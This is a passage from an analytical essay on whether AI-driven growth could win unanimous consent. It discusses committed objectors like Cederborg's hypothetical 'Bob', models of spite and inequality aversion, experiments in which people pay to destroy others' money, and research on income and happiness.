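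|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,300 | effectively zero |
| 1 in a billion | 8.3 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1 in 12 billion | 0.7 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 | 92% |

The chance that no one is a committed objector reaches 50% only if fewer than about 1 person in 12 billion is one. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have ever been born, so that rate would mean only about ten committed objectors in all of human history.

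This limit is too strict because it assumes that objectors arise independently. People learn their morals from one another, so committed objectors may come in groups. If they occurred only in sects of a thousand, the limit for an even chance of having no objectors would rise to about 1 person in 12 million, which is still extremely rare.

The calculation also assumes that a human being can have preferences like these. If that is possible, a population of 8.3 billion gives it many chances to happen. But if human psychology ensures that everyone would accept some offer, there are no committed objectors, however large the population. The uncertainty is therefore mostly about whether such preferences can exist, and much less about how common they are.

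Bob's demand that heretics be punished prevents unanimous agreement only if someone like Dave rejects it. Such people are easy to find, because almost everyone would refuse severe punishment. If Bob would settle for a mild punishment, such as a small fine, a rich society might pay heretics to accept it. But every heretic would have to agree, and some would refuse on principle to be punished for their beliefs.

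### Paying Bob, changing him or avoiding his objection

Another commenter challenged Cederborg at length, and at first put the chance that objections like Bob's would leave no Pareto improvement at 20%.

In the commenter's first example, nine heretics and one fanatic have a cake each, and pressing a button would make twenty more. The heretics want cake and don't want to be tortured. The fanatic's welfare rises by one for each cake he gets, falls by one for each cake a heretic gets, and rises when heretics are tortured. If everyone received two of the new cakes, his welfare would change by 2 − 18 = −16, so he would object. But if he gets eleven and each heretic gets one, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic gains 1. Everyone is better off and nobody is tortured, but the fanatic gets more than half the new cakes because of his hostility.

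This works because the fanatic will accept heretics getting cake if he gets one cake for each of theirs. Cederborg replied that no amount of cake would win Bob's agreement. One way to represent Bob's preferences is to rank outcomes the way a dictionary orders words. He looks first at whether an unethical AI rules the world and compares cake only between outcomes that are equal in that respect, so offering him eleven million cakes instead of eleven would not change his mind.

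The commenter also pointed out that fanatics and heretics already trade with each other. This is good evidence that most fanatics are not like Gregg and Jeff, because anyone who buys bread from a heretic makes the heretic better off. It is weaker evidence about Bob, who thinks the duty to punish falls on a mind with an AI's power and so can trade with heretics without contradicting himself. Markets also work without unanimity, so a person who refuses to deal with heretics can't stop his neighbours from doing so, and his refusal is easy to overlook.

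The proposal used people's extrapolated preferences rather than their present ones, and in another reply a commenter argued that preferences like Bob's might not survive reflection. If people disagree mainly because their experiences and knowledge differ, learning more should bring them closer together. Heresy might mean nothing to someone who had learned the truth about the universe. The commenter gave a 20% chance that Bob's views would disappear in this way.

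Cederborg answered that everyone like Bob would have to change their mind. If there were a million Bobs and reflection changed all but one in 100,000 of them, ten would still hold his view. He also expects Bob's view to be unusually stable, because it doesn't rest on a long chain of reasoning that new facts could break. He warns against designing the reflection process to make Bob harmless, since that would replace Bob's values instead of working out what they imply.

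Cederborg is probably too confident about this. A man who thinks heretics deserve punishment because a god commands it might well change his mind if he learned that no such god exists. Someone whose view never depended on a factual belief might keep it. Reflection could also produce new committed objectors, by leading people who now hold a principle loosely to decide that it allows no exceptions.

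The commenter thought there was an even chance of finding improvements that avoided Bob's objection. For example, a superintelligence could hand over control to an AI that was incapable of punishing Dave and therefore had no duty to. Or it could create many human-level AIs that each improved the world without ruling it. Cederborg replied that Bob would see deliberately creating a successor that can't punish as no different from refusing to punish, and that filling the world with human-level AIs would itself decide the world's fate.

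The commenter also gave an 80% chance that minds that knew everything and could reflect forever would find a solution nobody had yet thought of, and later noted how many options a universe with septillions of reachable stars would offer. Cederborg's answer applies to option search in general. If one person rejects every option that includes something and another rejects every option that lacks it, even a superintelligence can't find an option that both accept.

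If the three ways out were independent, the commenter's figures would imply an 8% chance that all of them fail (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2). The higher overall figure of 20% makes sense if the ways out tend to fail together, though the commenter said the numbers were neither stable nor precise.

The commenter later accepted that Bob's argument succeeds when the baseline is a world with no superintelligence, and suggested a baseline in which the AI exists but does nothing. Bob could no longer object to the AI being built, because it would already exist. Cederborg responded with Bob2, who shares Bob's morality but doesn't consider an AI a person if it never acts, so he doesn't think an inert AI can be an unethical ruler. For Bob2, things get worse as soon as the AI acts without punishing Dave. The commenter found Bob2 less convincing than Bob. Each change of baseline seems to require a more peculiar objector,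 but among billions of people, even very peculiar objectors may exist.

After looking at survey results on cruelty, the commenter became more pessimistic and agreed that preferences for other people's suffering made it very likely that no Pareto improvement existed.

### What a refusal requires

A committed objector doesn't need infinitely strong preferences. The commenter argued that Bob's can't be infinite, because he would surely put up with an AI that did nothing in exchange for the punishment of some heretics. Even if that is true, punishment may be the only thing Bob would accept. As with the loss of rank, money may do too little for him. On the flatter curve used earlier, no fortune can add more than 0.5 to the welfare of a person with a wealth of 1, so he will refuse any sum if an unethical AI would lower his welfare by 0.6. Committed objectors seem much less unusual when they need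 only care about the AI slightly more than about everything money could still do for them.

A superintelligence could offer objectors more than money. It might cure an objector's dying daughter, or build a community that lived entirely by his creed. Many people who would turn down a fortune on principle would find such offers very hard to refuse. The argument that a few objectors could block every change works only if at least one person would turn down all of these offers.

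It also matters what people are voting on. Bob objects to an AI that decides the fate of the world, not to ordinary reforms, and davidad's plan falls somewhere in between. It would confine the superintelligence and use it only to produce plans for limited tasks over a limited time, such as supplying clean water. Bob might not think of that as ruling. But the plan also calls for worldwide limits on computing power to stop others from building unsafe systems, and he might well object to an AI that helped enforce those limits while leaving heretics alone. davidad asked for something as close as possible to a Pareto improvement, so he could still pursue that aim if a strict one proved impossible.

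Only Gregg and Jeff could block small changes such as the dam, and whether they can depends on who has a vote. If only people whose own lives a change affects can object, Gregg has no say over a dam in a distant village, because his wish is about other people's lives and doesn't rest on any effect on himself. A Pareto improvement in the full sense has to respect that wish too. The distinction hardly matters for a ruling AI, because the AI would affect everyone.

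The choice of baseline might also weaken Bob's objection. He prefers a world without superintelligence, but his veto can't guarantee one. If his refusal meant that a less scrupulous group would build an AI that also spared heretics, he would get the future he was trying to prevent, so he might reluctantly let the better version go ahead. The "no superintelligence" baseline removes this reason to consent, because it compares every plan with a world that may no longer be possible.

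On the other hand, asking for Bob's consent may make him harder to satisfy. Cederborg says that Gregg doesn't want a world in which he "has agreed to tolerate" an unethical AI. Many people put up with things they consider wicked as long as nobody asks them to approve. A vote makes them partly responsible for the result, so someone who would have tolerated an AI he disliked might refuse to vote for it. A rule that treated silence as agreement would probably lead to fewer refusals than one that required everyone to say yes.

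### Telling refusal from talk

*What is malevolence?*, an essay on traits such as sadism and callousness, reports that over 16% of more than 37,000 survey respondents agreed or strongly agreed that they "would like to make some people suffer", even if it meant suffering with them. The same share of the world's population would be about 1.3 billion people. If each of them had only a 1 in 1.9 billion chance of being a committed objector, there would still be about a 50% chance that at least one was.

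In another survey, researchers asked people in six countries about eternal punishment. They kept the 1,084 of 3,082 participants whose answers met their standards for attention and consistency. They then counted those who wanted hell to be created, chose "forever" as the length of the punishment and thought at least 1% of people deserved unbearable pain forever. This group made up 11–14% of the remaining participants in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. The researchers warn that answers to such abstract questions are unreliable.

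Neither survey tested whether participants would turn down something they wanted rather than give up the idea that some people deserve hell. They lost nothing by endorsing it. A person can sincerely want his enemies to suffer and still prefer a cure for his own illness to their suffering. The surveys therefore support Cederborg's claim that the ingredients of Bob's morality are common, but they don't show that anyone would hold to it no matter what he had to give up.

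How people have acted under pressure is better evidence. The Nazi authorities offered imprisoned Jehovah's Witnesses their freedom if they signed a declaration renouncing their faith, and most refused. Suicide attackers give up their lives for a cause, although those who expect paradise may believe they are getting something better in return. These people made great sacrifices to stay true to their own beliefs. Bob has to go further and turn down enormous benefits because of how an AI treats someone else. But if he believes that voting for the change would betray his faith, his refusal is closer to theirs.

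Cederborg expects many fanatics to give in. Some would do so when they faced real danger, and he suspects a few would abandon their whole moral outlook for a really nice cake. But until they get an offer, they may look exactly like Bob. A unanimity rule also gives people a reason to imitate him, since someone who seems certain to refuse may get larger and larger offers.

Some objectors who were bluffing would accept a final offer if they believed that nothing better would follow. But a person who refuses a million dollars might still accept more, and no series of refusals can prove that a higher offer would also fail. Psychologists have tested such refusals in experiments, though with far smaller offers than a superintelligence could make.

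People's choices about small risks might reveal more than their claims to have no price. Suppose a man says no sum could make up for living under an unethical AI, but takes $1,000 to accept a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of it. If he treats risks consistently, his price for the outcome is about a billion dollars. A committed objector of the dictionary-like kind would refuse the risk for any sum. He would also have trouble justifying a holiday when he could spend the money on preventing such an AI, and very few people live like that. This is a good reason to doubt most people who claim to have no price. It is weaker evidence about the rare exceptions, and people are bad at judging tiny probabilities.

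A superintelligence might be able to tell from an objector's history whether he was bluffing, but among billions of people even rare mistakes would matter. Mistaking a bluffer for a committed objector could mean abandoning a good change needlessly, and the opposite mistake could mean wasting years on offers that would never work. Even a perfect test wouldn't get a committed objector to consent, though it would show everyone else that further offers were pointless.

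## How much envy and spite agreement can survive

A committed objector refuses every offer, but most people who resent others' good fortune would probably agree if paid enough. However, paying one of them may offend another, just as paying the fisherman for the damage to his river gave the farmer a reason to object. Whether any set of payments can get everyone to agree depends on how much people mind one another's gains.

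### When growth can please everyone

*Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium* (Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues, 2011) studies economies whose members care about other people's well-being as well as their own. It distinguishes a person's material well-being, which leaves out all comparison with others, from their full preferences, which include any envy, spite or kindness. An economy satisfies social monotonicity if any increase in resources can be shared out so that everyone is better off by their full preferences.

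Under social monotonicity, if an arrangement leaves goods unused or could be changed to make everyone materially better off at once, some division of the improvement will make every member better off, even after allowing for envy and spite. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone will find or propose that division.

The condition fails in an example that Dufwenberg and colleagues call the "Hateful Society". Each of its two members values a unit of his own well-being at 1 and a unit of the other's at −2. If each has one unit, each has a utility of 1 − 2 = −1. Destroying everything would give both a utility of 0, so they would vote unanimously to do it.

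Once they have nothing, they would never both accept an offer of new goods. Their two utilities always add up to minus their total well-being, so producing anything makes at least one of them worse off. For example, if the first got 4 units of well-being and the second got 1, their utilities would be 4 − 2 = 2 and 1 − 8 = −7, and the second would object.

People like this might trade for years without anyone noticing their hatred. Dufwenberg and colleagues prove that if a person's ranking of goods for himself doesn't depend on what others have, he behaves in a competitive market exactly as a selfish person with the same tastes would. A spiteful fisherman still wants bread and takes its price as given, but a veto would let him block his neighbours' gains. So peaceful trade is poor evidence that people would vote to enrich each other.

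### Spite in a large population

A simple illustration extends the idea to many people. Suppose a change brings person *i* a material gain of *gᵢ*, and the average gain across the population is *G*. His utility rises by *gᵢ* − *sᵢG*, where *sᵢ* measures how much he minds other people's gains. Everyone can come out ahead exactly when the average of *s* across the population, *S*, is below 1. The proof takes two lines:

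- The average rise in utility is *G* − *SG* = *G*(1 − *S*). If *S* is 1 or more, this is not positive, so it is impossible for everyone to gain.
- If *S* is below 1, give each person a material gain of *G*(*sᵢ* + 1 − *S*). These gains average *G*, and everyone's utility rises by *G*(1 − *S*), which is positive.

A person with an *s* of 1 cares only about being above average, so he gets nothing out of growth that everyone shares equally. A person with an *s* above 1 would rather nobody gained anything, himself included. Agreement on growth is impossible only if the average person's *s* is at least 1. Each member of the Hateful Society has an *s* of 4/3.

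The table applies the rule to 1,000 people with an average gain of 10. Everyone who isn't very spiteful has an *s* of 0.2.

| Very spiteful people | Average *s* | Each very spiteful person gets | Everyone else gets | Rise in each person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | – | 10 | 8 |
| One, with *s* = 100 | 0.30 | 1,007 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| 100, with *s* = 5 | 0.68 | 53 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| 200, with *s* = 5 | 1.16 | no division works | no division works | – |

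The others can therefore buy the agreement of one extremely spiteful person by giving up about a tenth of their gains, but they can't buy the agreement of two hundred moderately spiteful people, because every payment to one of them offends the other 199.

Spite often targets a group rather than everyone, and a similar rule applies. Suppose two equally large nations each count a unit of the other's gain as a loss of *w* units. Both can gain only if the product of their *w* values is less than 1. If one nation has a *w* of 3 and the other a *w* of 0.2, the first can take 4 units and the second 1, which leaves them 1 and 0.2 better off. If both have a *w* of 1.1, no division of the gains benefits both, even though each hates the other far less than the first nation did in the previous example.

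These results assume that each additional unit of material gain adds as much to a person's welfare as the one before. On Drexler's logarithmic scale, a spiteful person with an *s* of 100 in a population of billions would need a welfare gain about 100 times as large as everyone else's. If the others got 1% richer, he would have to become 2.7 times richer, which would be easy to arrange. But if their wealth doubled, his would have to grow by a factor of about 10³⁰. A big improvement could then be harder to agree on than a small one. If extra wealth eventually stopped adding to his welfare, even unlimited wealth might not be enough to get his agreement.

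Tailored payments also reward hostility. In the example, anyone who could convincingly overstate their *s* by one point would receive an extra payment almost as large as the average gain. An equal split removes the reason to pretend, as the flat payments for pollution did. But it leaves anyone with an *s* above 1 worse off, so it can win unanimous consent only if nobody's *s* is that high, whereas tailored shares only require the average *s* to be below 1.

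### Minding the gap

Many people who resent a rich neighbour dislike the gap between them, but don't want everyone to be poorer. Economists call this dislike inequality aversion. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published the standard model of it in 1999. With two people, a person's utility is his own money, minus α times any amount he is behind the other, minus β times any amount he is ahead. Economists often call α envy and β guilt. In larger groups, the model averages the gaps.

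If everyone receives the same extra amount, the gaps between people stay the same and everyone's utility rises by that amount. This is true for any α, so even someone with an α of 1,000 would vote for equal growth. So would someone with a negative β, who enjoys being ahead. If he minds being behind exactly as much as he enjoys being ahead, then in a large population his preferences match those of someone whose *s* is α/(1 + α). This is always below 1, so he would prefer equal gains for everyone to no gains, however much he wants to be ahead.

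*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) pooled 289 estimates of α and β from 40 articles. The average α was 0.467, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 0.302 and 0.642. The average β was 0.331, with a 95% range of 0.266 to 0.396. In a two-person comparison, someone with this α would pay up to about 32p to make a richer person £1 poorer. Someone with this β would give up £1 if it brought a poorer person more than about £2.

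The second figure favors agreement, because it means that people who are ahead typically welcome gains for those behind them. But the estimates varied widely. About 40% of the estimates of α were zero or negative, as were 21 of the 144 estimates of β. Estimates of α were also higher when they came from games between people than from one person's choices between divisions of money. Correcting for possible publication bias lowered the average α to 0.340 and raised the average β to 0.400.

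Growth in proportion to existing wealth is harder to agree on. Suppose the fisherman has 20, the miller has 100, and the fisherman has an α of 0.467. His utility is 20 − 0.467 × 80, or about −17. If both men's wealth doubles, his utility falls to 40 − 0.467 × 160, or about −35, so he would vote against the change even though it doubles his money. If both men receive 20 instead, his utility rises by 20. With this α, he objects to proportional growth whenever the miller is more than about 3.1 times as rich as he is.

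This is a problem for Drexler's hope of enriching everyone while preserving their ranking, because the gaps between them would become enormous. But the calculation assumes that the fisherman compares amounts of money. If he compares welfare on a logarithmic scale, doubling everyone's wealth leaves all the gaps unchanged, and he has no reason to object. Giving everyone the same amount is safer, because the gap between the two men stays the same in money and shrinks on the logarithmic scale. Only a rich person who enjoyed being ahead might then object.

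### What people pay to make others poorer

In their review *Social Preferences*, Fehr and Charness (2024) conclude that purely self-interested people are a minority. Most people who care about others' incomes are not spiteful, but some will spend their own money to make others poorer.

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, recruited 116 people, mostly students, to play in groups of four. The players first won or lost money by betting. Two in each group also received a larger allowance and a gift because their surnames came first in the alphabet. By the end of this stage, the favoured players averaged about £11 and the others about £6. Everyone could then secretly destroy other players' money, paying between 2p and 25p of their own for each £1 destroyed.

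In Zizzo and Oswald's main sessions, 62.5% of players destroyed some of the other players' money, and the average player lost 48.7% of his earnings this way. Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 25p to stop most jealous burning, but the amount destroyed only began to fall noticeably at that price. Players burned the most money from the richest. Those who hadn't received gifts seemed to care whether others deserved their money, while those who had may have been retaliating in advance against people they expected to burn theirs.

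About 30% of those who burned money ended with a negative balance, which the experimenters reset to zero. A player who expected the reset could have burned more for free, but Zizzo and Oswald looked for signs of this and found none.

Even people who aren't spiteful have a reason to destroy someone else's money if it was an unfair gift. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to remove such reasons. They paid 40 students at Tilburg University to evaluate magazine advertisements. After each round, paired students could destroy up to 80 cents of each other's pay at no cost. When victims could see whether their partner had done this, students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions. In other sessions, a random loss also reduced everyone's pay, so victims usually couldn't tell whether their partner was to blame, and students destroyed money in 39.4% of decisions.

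Students with little money destroyed no more of their partners' pay than other students did, which counts against inequality aversion as the reason. But destroying pay was free, so it shows only that a student valued the partner's loss at least slightly. Students may also have feared that their partners would destroy their pay.

Later experiments help separate fear from spite. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews a game in which one player can pay to wipe out another's earnings and leave him unable to retaliate. When both players had this power, 77.8% of games ended in destruction, but nobody used it when only one player had it. In a simpler version, the rates were about half and 4%, respectively. In other one-sided games, however, 15.5% and about 11% of players destroyed money even though they had nothing to fear. The last figure comes from an online experiment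 with more than 400 Americans in which destruction was free.

Fear may explain much of the destruction in two-sided games. It would matter less in a vote on a change that made everyone safer and richer, but more between rivals like Drexler's two parties, if one thought the other might use its gains to fund an attack. In that case, a credible promise of safety might do more than money to secure agreement.

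*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants. People reduced others' incomes in about 29% of the decisions in which they could, and destroyed about 20% of the maximum amount. The rate ranged from 14% in games that began with an opportunity to cooperate to 60% in games modelled on vendettas. Field and online experiments produced more destruction than laboratory ones, so the artificial laboratory setting is unlikely to fully explain the behaviour. Karakostas and colleagues did not find that journals favoured results with more destruction.

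Someone who pays 25p to destroy £1 reveals that he minds another person's £1 gain at least a quarter as much as he values £1 of his own. That is far below the level of hatred that makes agreement impossible, so these rates of destruction don't measure the share of people who would veto growth. According to Jeon and Mago, almost every experiment that charges for destruction makes it cheaper than the damage it does. In the one exception, each player lost as much as he took from every other member of his group. When that study's experimenters described the money as the group's common property, players destroyed almost none of it. The wording may explain this, as Jeon and Mago suggest, but the high price may have helped.

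As a rough calculation, suppose 15.5% of people are spiteful, the highest share in the one-sided games, and everyone else is indifferent to others' gains. The spiteful would need an average *s* of about 6.5 to bring the population's average up to the limit of 1. They would have to be willing to give up £6.50 each to stop everyone gaining an average of £1. Kind people, who have a negative *s*, would lower the average, so the spiteful would need an even higher *s*. The average could rise in places torn by conflict, but nothing in these experiments suggests that humanity as a whole is close to the limit.

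### Voting rules that invite or discourage spite

The experiments also suggest that a secret ballot could produce several times as many spiteful vetoes as an open one, if Abbink and Sadrieh's students are a guide. But Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the low rate of open destruction to fear of retaliation rather than kindness. An open ballot might therefore also silence honest objectors, which would defeat the purpose of a veto.

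Karakostas and colleagues found weak evidence that players destroyed each other's money less often when other participants could see what they did, though not when only the victim could. They found stronger evidence that people destroy less often when everyone has earned or received their money by a fair procedure. In the games closest to Abbink and Sadrieh's and Zizzo and Oswald's, a fair procedure cut the frequency of destruction by about nine percentage points. People would probably also accept unequal shares of AI-driven growth more readily if they thought the rules for dividing it were fair.

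People are nastier when they share responsibility. According to Jeon and Mago, *Nastiness in Groups*, by Bauer and colleagues, reports experiments with more than 10,000 people. The rate of destruction rose from roughly 4% to 13% when people decided as part of a group and nobody could trace the choice to one member. It fell again when members had to justify their choices to one another. This is an argument for giving vetoes to individuals rather than to nations or churches, though it would mean many more vetoes.

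Spite can also spread. In another experiment that Jeon and Mago review, teenagers in eastern Slovakia could destroy the money of either Roma or members of their own ethnic group. After seeing peers behave destructively, they were more than twice as likely to copy them if the target was Roma than if the target belonged to their own group. When their peers were peaceful, this discrimination almost disappeared. A political campaign could therefore raise or lower a population's average *s* before a vote.

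### Whether abundance would soften spite

If people are more spiteful when they are short of necessities, abundance might remove some of the spite that prevents agreement. In a study published in 2014, Sebastian Prediger, Björn Vollan and Benedikt Herrmann compared livestock herders in southern Namibia from areas with good and poor grazing but similar cultures and politics. Jeon and Mago report that 40% of herders from the areas with poor grazing paid to destroy another person's money, compared with 23.3% from the areas with good grazing.

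Part of the difference came from how herders responded to expected attacks. Among those who thought the other player would destroy their money, 93% in the poorer areas destroyed his, compared with 69% in the richer areas. But herders from the poorer areas were also more destructive when they expected no attack, at 22% compared with 7%. A study of Syrian refugees likewise found more destruction in camp districts with fewer facilities.

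This is encouraging, but herders with poor grazing both have less and compete with their neighbours for grass. Abundance could end that competition without ending competition for rank. Jeon and Mago also cite contrary evidence that people with better access to markets were more destructive, particularly where religious norms and community punishment were weak. If growth erodes the customs that restrain spite, it might do harm as well as good.

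Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis*, reports that people of higher social class are slightly more likely to act generously or cooperatively. But class is largely about where someone stands relative to others. If people are generous because they are near the top, making everyone richer won't make everyone more generous.

Growth might also change what people believe. The anthropologist George Foster argued in the 1960s that many peasant societies had an "image of limited good", in which one family's gain had to be another's loss. Economists now call this zero-sum thinking. It differs from spite because it is a belief about how the world works. A person with no ill will may veto his neighbour's gain if he thinks he will lose by it. Compensation should satisfy him if he trusts that it will last.

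Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, surveyed 20,400 US residents. They asked whether one side's gains came at the other's expense between citizens and noncitizens, trading countries, ethnic groups, and income classes. They combined the answers into a scale of zero-sum thinking from 0 to 1. They also asked how well off each person's family had been in earlier generations.

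People whose families had moved up economically were less zero-sum in their thinking. Each step up from their parents' position, on a five-point scale, went with a zero-sum score between 0.02 and 0.04 lower, which is modest given that scores typically varied by about 0.2. The finding also gives little reason to expect that making everyone richer would reduce zero-sum thinking, because Chinoy and colleagues measured families' incomes relative to other households at the time, and not everyone can rise in that ranking.

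Chinoy and colleagues' international evidence is more relevant. In a survey covering 72 countries, people who experienced more economic growth in their first 20 years thought in less zero-sum terms later in life. The comparison controlled for lasting differences between countries and between birth years. It doesn't prove that growth caused the change, but growth, unlike relative mobility, can reach everyone. If the effect is real, it will be slow. Adults who grew up in stagnant economies would vote on the first big proposals, and Chinoy and colleagues think that zero-sum beliefs can outlast the conditions that produced them.

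### From pocket money to a veto on growth

Most of these experiments involved less money than the price of a good dinner. A player may act out of spite when it costs that little but not when it costs much more. Jeon and Mago cite a comparison of real and imaginary payments in which real money slightly reduced destruction but left people's responses to price and inequality about the same. This is some evidence that players take the games seriously, but little evidence of how they would act if the stakes were enormous.

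The ultimatum game comes closest to a vote that requires unanimity. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, the second player refuses any share below α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is about 24% when α is 0.467, and it approaches but never reaches a half as α rises. In the model, the threshold doesn't depend on the size of the sum, so a person who turned down £2 out of £10 would also turn down £2 million out of £10 million.

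For *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), Steffen Andersen and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in villages in north-eastern India. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The sums ranged from 20 rupees to 20,000, which was most of a year's pay. People were much less likely to refuse the same percentage when the sum was large, and at the highest stakes almost nobody refused. This is probably the best experimental evidence that abundance would overcome envy, because villagers who could have punished a greedy offer by vetoing it accepted it instead.

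But those villagers were poor, and a year's pay could change their lives. The deciding factor seems to be how much a person needs what he would give up. The first great increase in wealth might matter to most people as the 20,000 rupees did to the villagers. Once they were rich, a further increase, however large, might seem more like the 20 rupees, and they could afford to turn it down out of resentment. That is another reason to settle the division of future growth early, while people still badly want it.

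How people see the baseline may matter too. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, a meta-analysis of 33 studies, found that people with the power to refuse demanded significantly more when the players were dividing a loss rather than a gain. A proposal to share the proceeds of AI may therefore meet less resistance than one to share the harm to people whose jobs it replaces, even if both leave everyone with the same amount.

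A deeper uncertainty is how envy grows with the number of people. In a game with two or four players, someone who minds another player's gain at a rate of 0.1, so that a £1 gain feels like a 10p loss, poses no obstacle to agreement. If he minded every person's gain at that rate, a gain of £1 for each of 8.3 billion people would feel to him like a loss of £830 million. The models of spite and inequality aversion avoid this by averaging over other people rather than adding them up, and the small experiments can't show which is right. Averaging seems much closer to how people live. Few people would be very upset if billions of strangers got a pay rise, and people mostly envy those they know.

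Experiments also measure typical people much better than extreme ones. A single person with an *s* above 1 could block an equal split, and even a sample of 24,086 people could easily miss someone that rare. This limitation matters less if an AI can tailor each person's share.

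## Whether every loss has a price

Money can win over a spiteful voter, or someone who stands to lose a home, a way of life or a holy place, only as long as more money still makes them better off. Whether AI-driven growth could compensate all of these people depends on how much they value extra wealth once they already have plenty, and on whether they would accept wealth in exchange for such things at all.

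### Two curves for the value of wealth

Let *c* be a person's consumption as a multiple of today's. On Drexler's logarithmic scale, the person's welfare is ln *c*. On the flatter curve, under which people were content with an equal share, it is 1 − 1/*c* in these units. Both are zero today, when *c* is 1. *c* has to reach *e*ᴸ on the first curve and 1/(1 − *L*) on the second to make up for a welfare loss of *L*.

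| Size of the loss | Consumption needed if welfare is ln *c* | Consumption needed if welfare is 1 − 1/*c* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 times today's | 2 times today's |
| 0.7 | 2 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.9 | 2.5 times | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 2.7 times | 100 times |
| 1 | 2.7 times | no amount is enough |
| 6.9 | about 1,000 times | no amount is enough |

On the flatter curve, welfare can never rise by more than 1, so no surplus can make up for a loss of 1 or more. Losses short of catastrophe can be that large, since halving a person's consumption takes his welfare from 0 to −1. No surplus could compensate him for a harm he minds as much as that. He would also turn down a coin toss between halving his consumption and becoming a trillionaire, which is timid but not absurd. On the logarithmic scale, doubling his consumption would make up for the same harm.

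Satiation therefore both helps and hinders agreement, as it did with rank. People on the flatter curve have almost no reason to fight over shares of a much larger economy, but a larger share also does almost nothing to compensate them for losses that aren't material.

Both calculations assume that the loss stays the same size as people get richer. Wealth could shrink some losses, since a rich family can rebuild its house on another hill. It could also enlarge others, since a person with a wonderful life has more to lose from a change that might kill him.

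It is hard to tell from evidence on ordinary incomes whether welfare has a ceiling. Suppose welfare is 10 − 10/*c*⁰·¹, where *c* is consumption and starts at 1. Doubling consumption then adds 0.67, which would be hard to distinguish in a survey from the 0.69 it adds on the logarithmic scale. After a thousandfold rise, however, welfare is 5.0 instead of 6.9, and it can never exceed 10.

### What surveys of income and happiness show

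In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' daily mood improved with income only up to about $75,000 a year. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. He collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans, who answered questions on their phones at intervals about how they felt. Average happiness kept rising with the logarithm of income.

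The two sides then reanalysed the phone data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). They found that happiness levelled off at higher incomes only among the least happy 15 to 20% of people. At the 15th percentile of happiness, each unit of log income went with 1.90 more points of happiness below $100,000, but only 0.34 above it, which they could not distinguish from zero. In the middle of the distribution, happiness rose steadily with log income, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000 than below. They suggested that money may not relieve the miseries that remain at high incomes, such as heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression.

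If that is right, it matters more for a unanimity rule than the rising average does, because the rule depends on the people who are hardest to compensate. But the evidence for it is shaky. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that Killingsworth and colleagues took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it. Their method also allowed happiness to jump at the threshold. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, a straight line fitted about as well as a bent one. Any flattening among the unhappy seemed to begin only above $200,000, where there were few people to study.

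Killingsworth has since compared the life satisfaction of the American workers he had studied with that of millionaires from around the world and people on the Forbes 400 list, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*. People with low incomes averaged just above 4 on a 7-point scale, and the wealthiest groups scored close to 6. The gap between middle earners and the wealthy was nearly three times the gap between middle earners and the poor. This is evidence against a low ceiling on how much money can raise life satisfaction, although the very rich also enjoy high rank, which growth can't give to everyone.

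The effect of income on mood is small, however. Killingsworth and colleagues put the difference in mood between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000 at about five points on a 100-point scale. If the same trend continued, a thousandfold rise in income would add about 12 points. They also report Kahneman and Deaton's finding that a fourfold difference in income affects mood less than a third as much as a headache does. If mood rises with the logarithm of income, a person would need more than 64 times their income to offset a headache. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites several studies, including work based on the American Time Use Survey, that found no relationship between income and daily happiness.

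These surveys compare different people, so they don't prove that money causes the differences. People also consider more than their mood when they vote. For example, someone may accept a headache for far less than 64 times his income because he wants to send his children to university. The surveys make it plausible that wealth keeps its value well beyond today's middle incomes, but they provide little evidence about people a thousand times richer than today's middle earners.

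### The wants that fade slowest

Some wants may never be fully satisfied, however much a person has. In an essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect very rich people to spend mostly on such wants, and warn that these may not be generous. Somebody might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more shrines to himself. They estimate that billionaires could earn around $800 billion a year from their total wealth of about $16 trillion, but give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those potential earnings.

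Even one want of this kind removes the ceiling on compensation, as long as money can buy more of what the person wants. Suppose a woman's comforts add to her welfare along the flatter curve, and each unit she spends on planting forests adds 0.001. She does best to spend everything on comforts until she consumes about 32 times as much as today, and then to put any further money into forests. Comforts alone could never make up for a welfare loss of 1.5, but an income of about 560 times today's consumption could, because she would spend most of it on forests.

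That doesn't work if what she wants is for one particular forest to remain standing. She might also refuse to sell that forest for any sum, even one that could buy her a thousand others. A protected value is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other material benefits. Someone with a protected value may still accept something that isn't material, so they are not necessarily a committed objector like Cederborg's Bob.

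### When an offer of money lowers support

The best-known case comes from Switzerland, where the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community, then asked again with an offer of compensation. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a summary of their 1997 paper, reports that acceptance fell from 50.8% to 24.6% in a survey of 305 residents, and from 41.0% to 27.4% in another of 206. The size of the offer made no difference.

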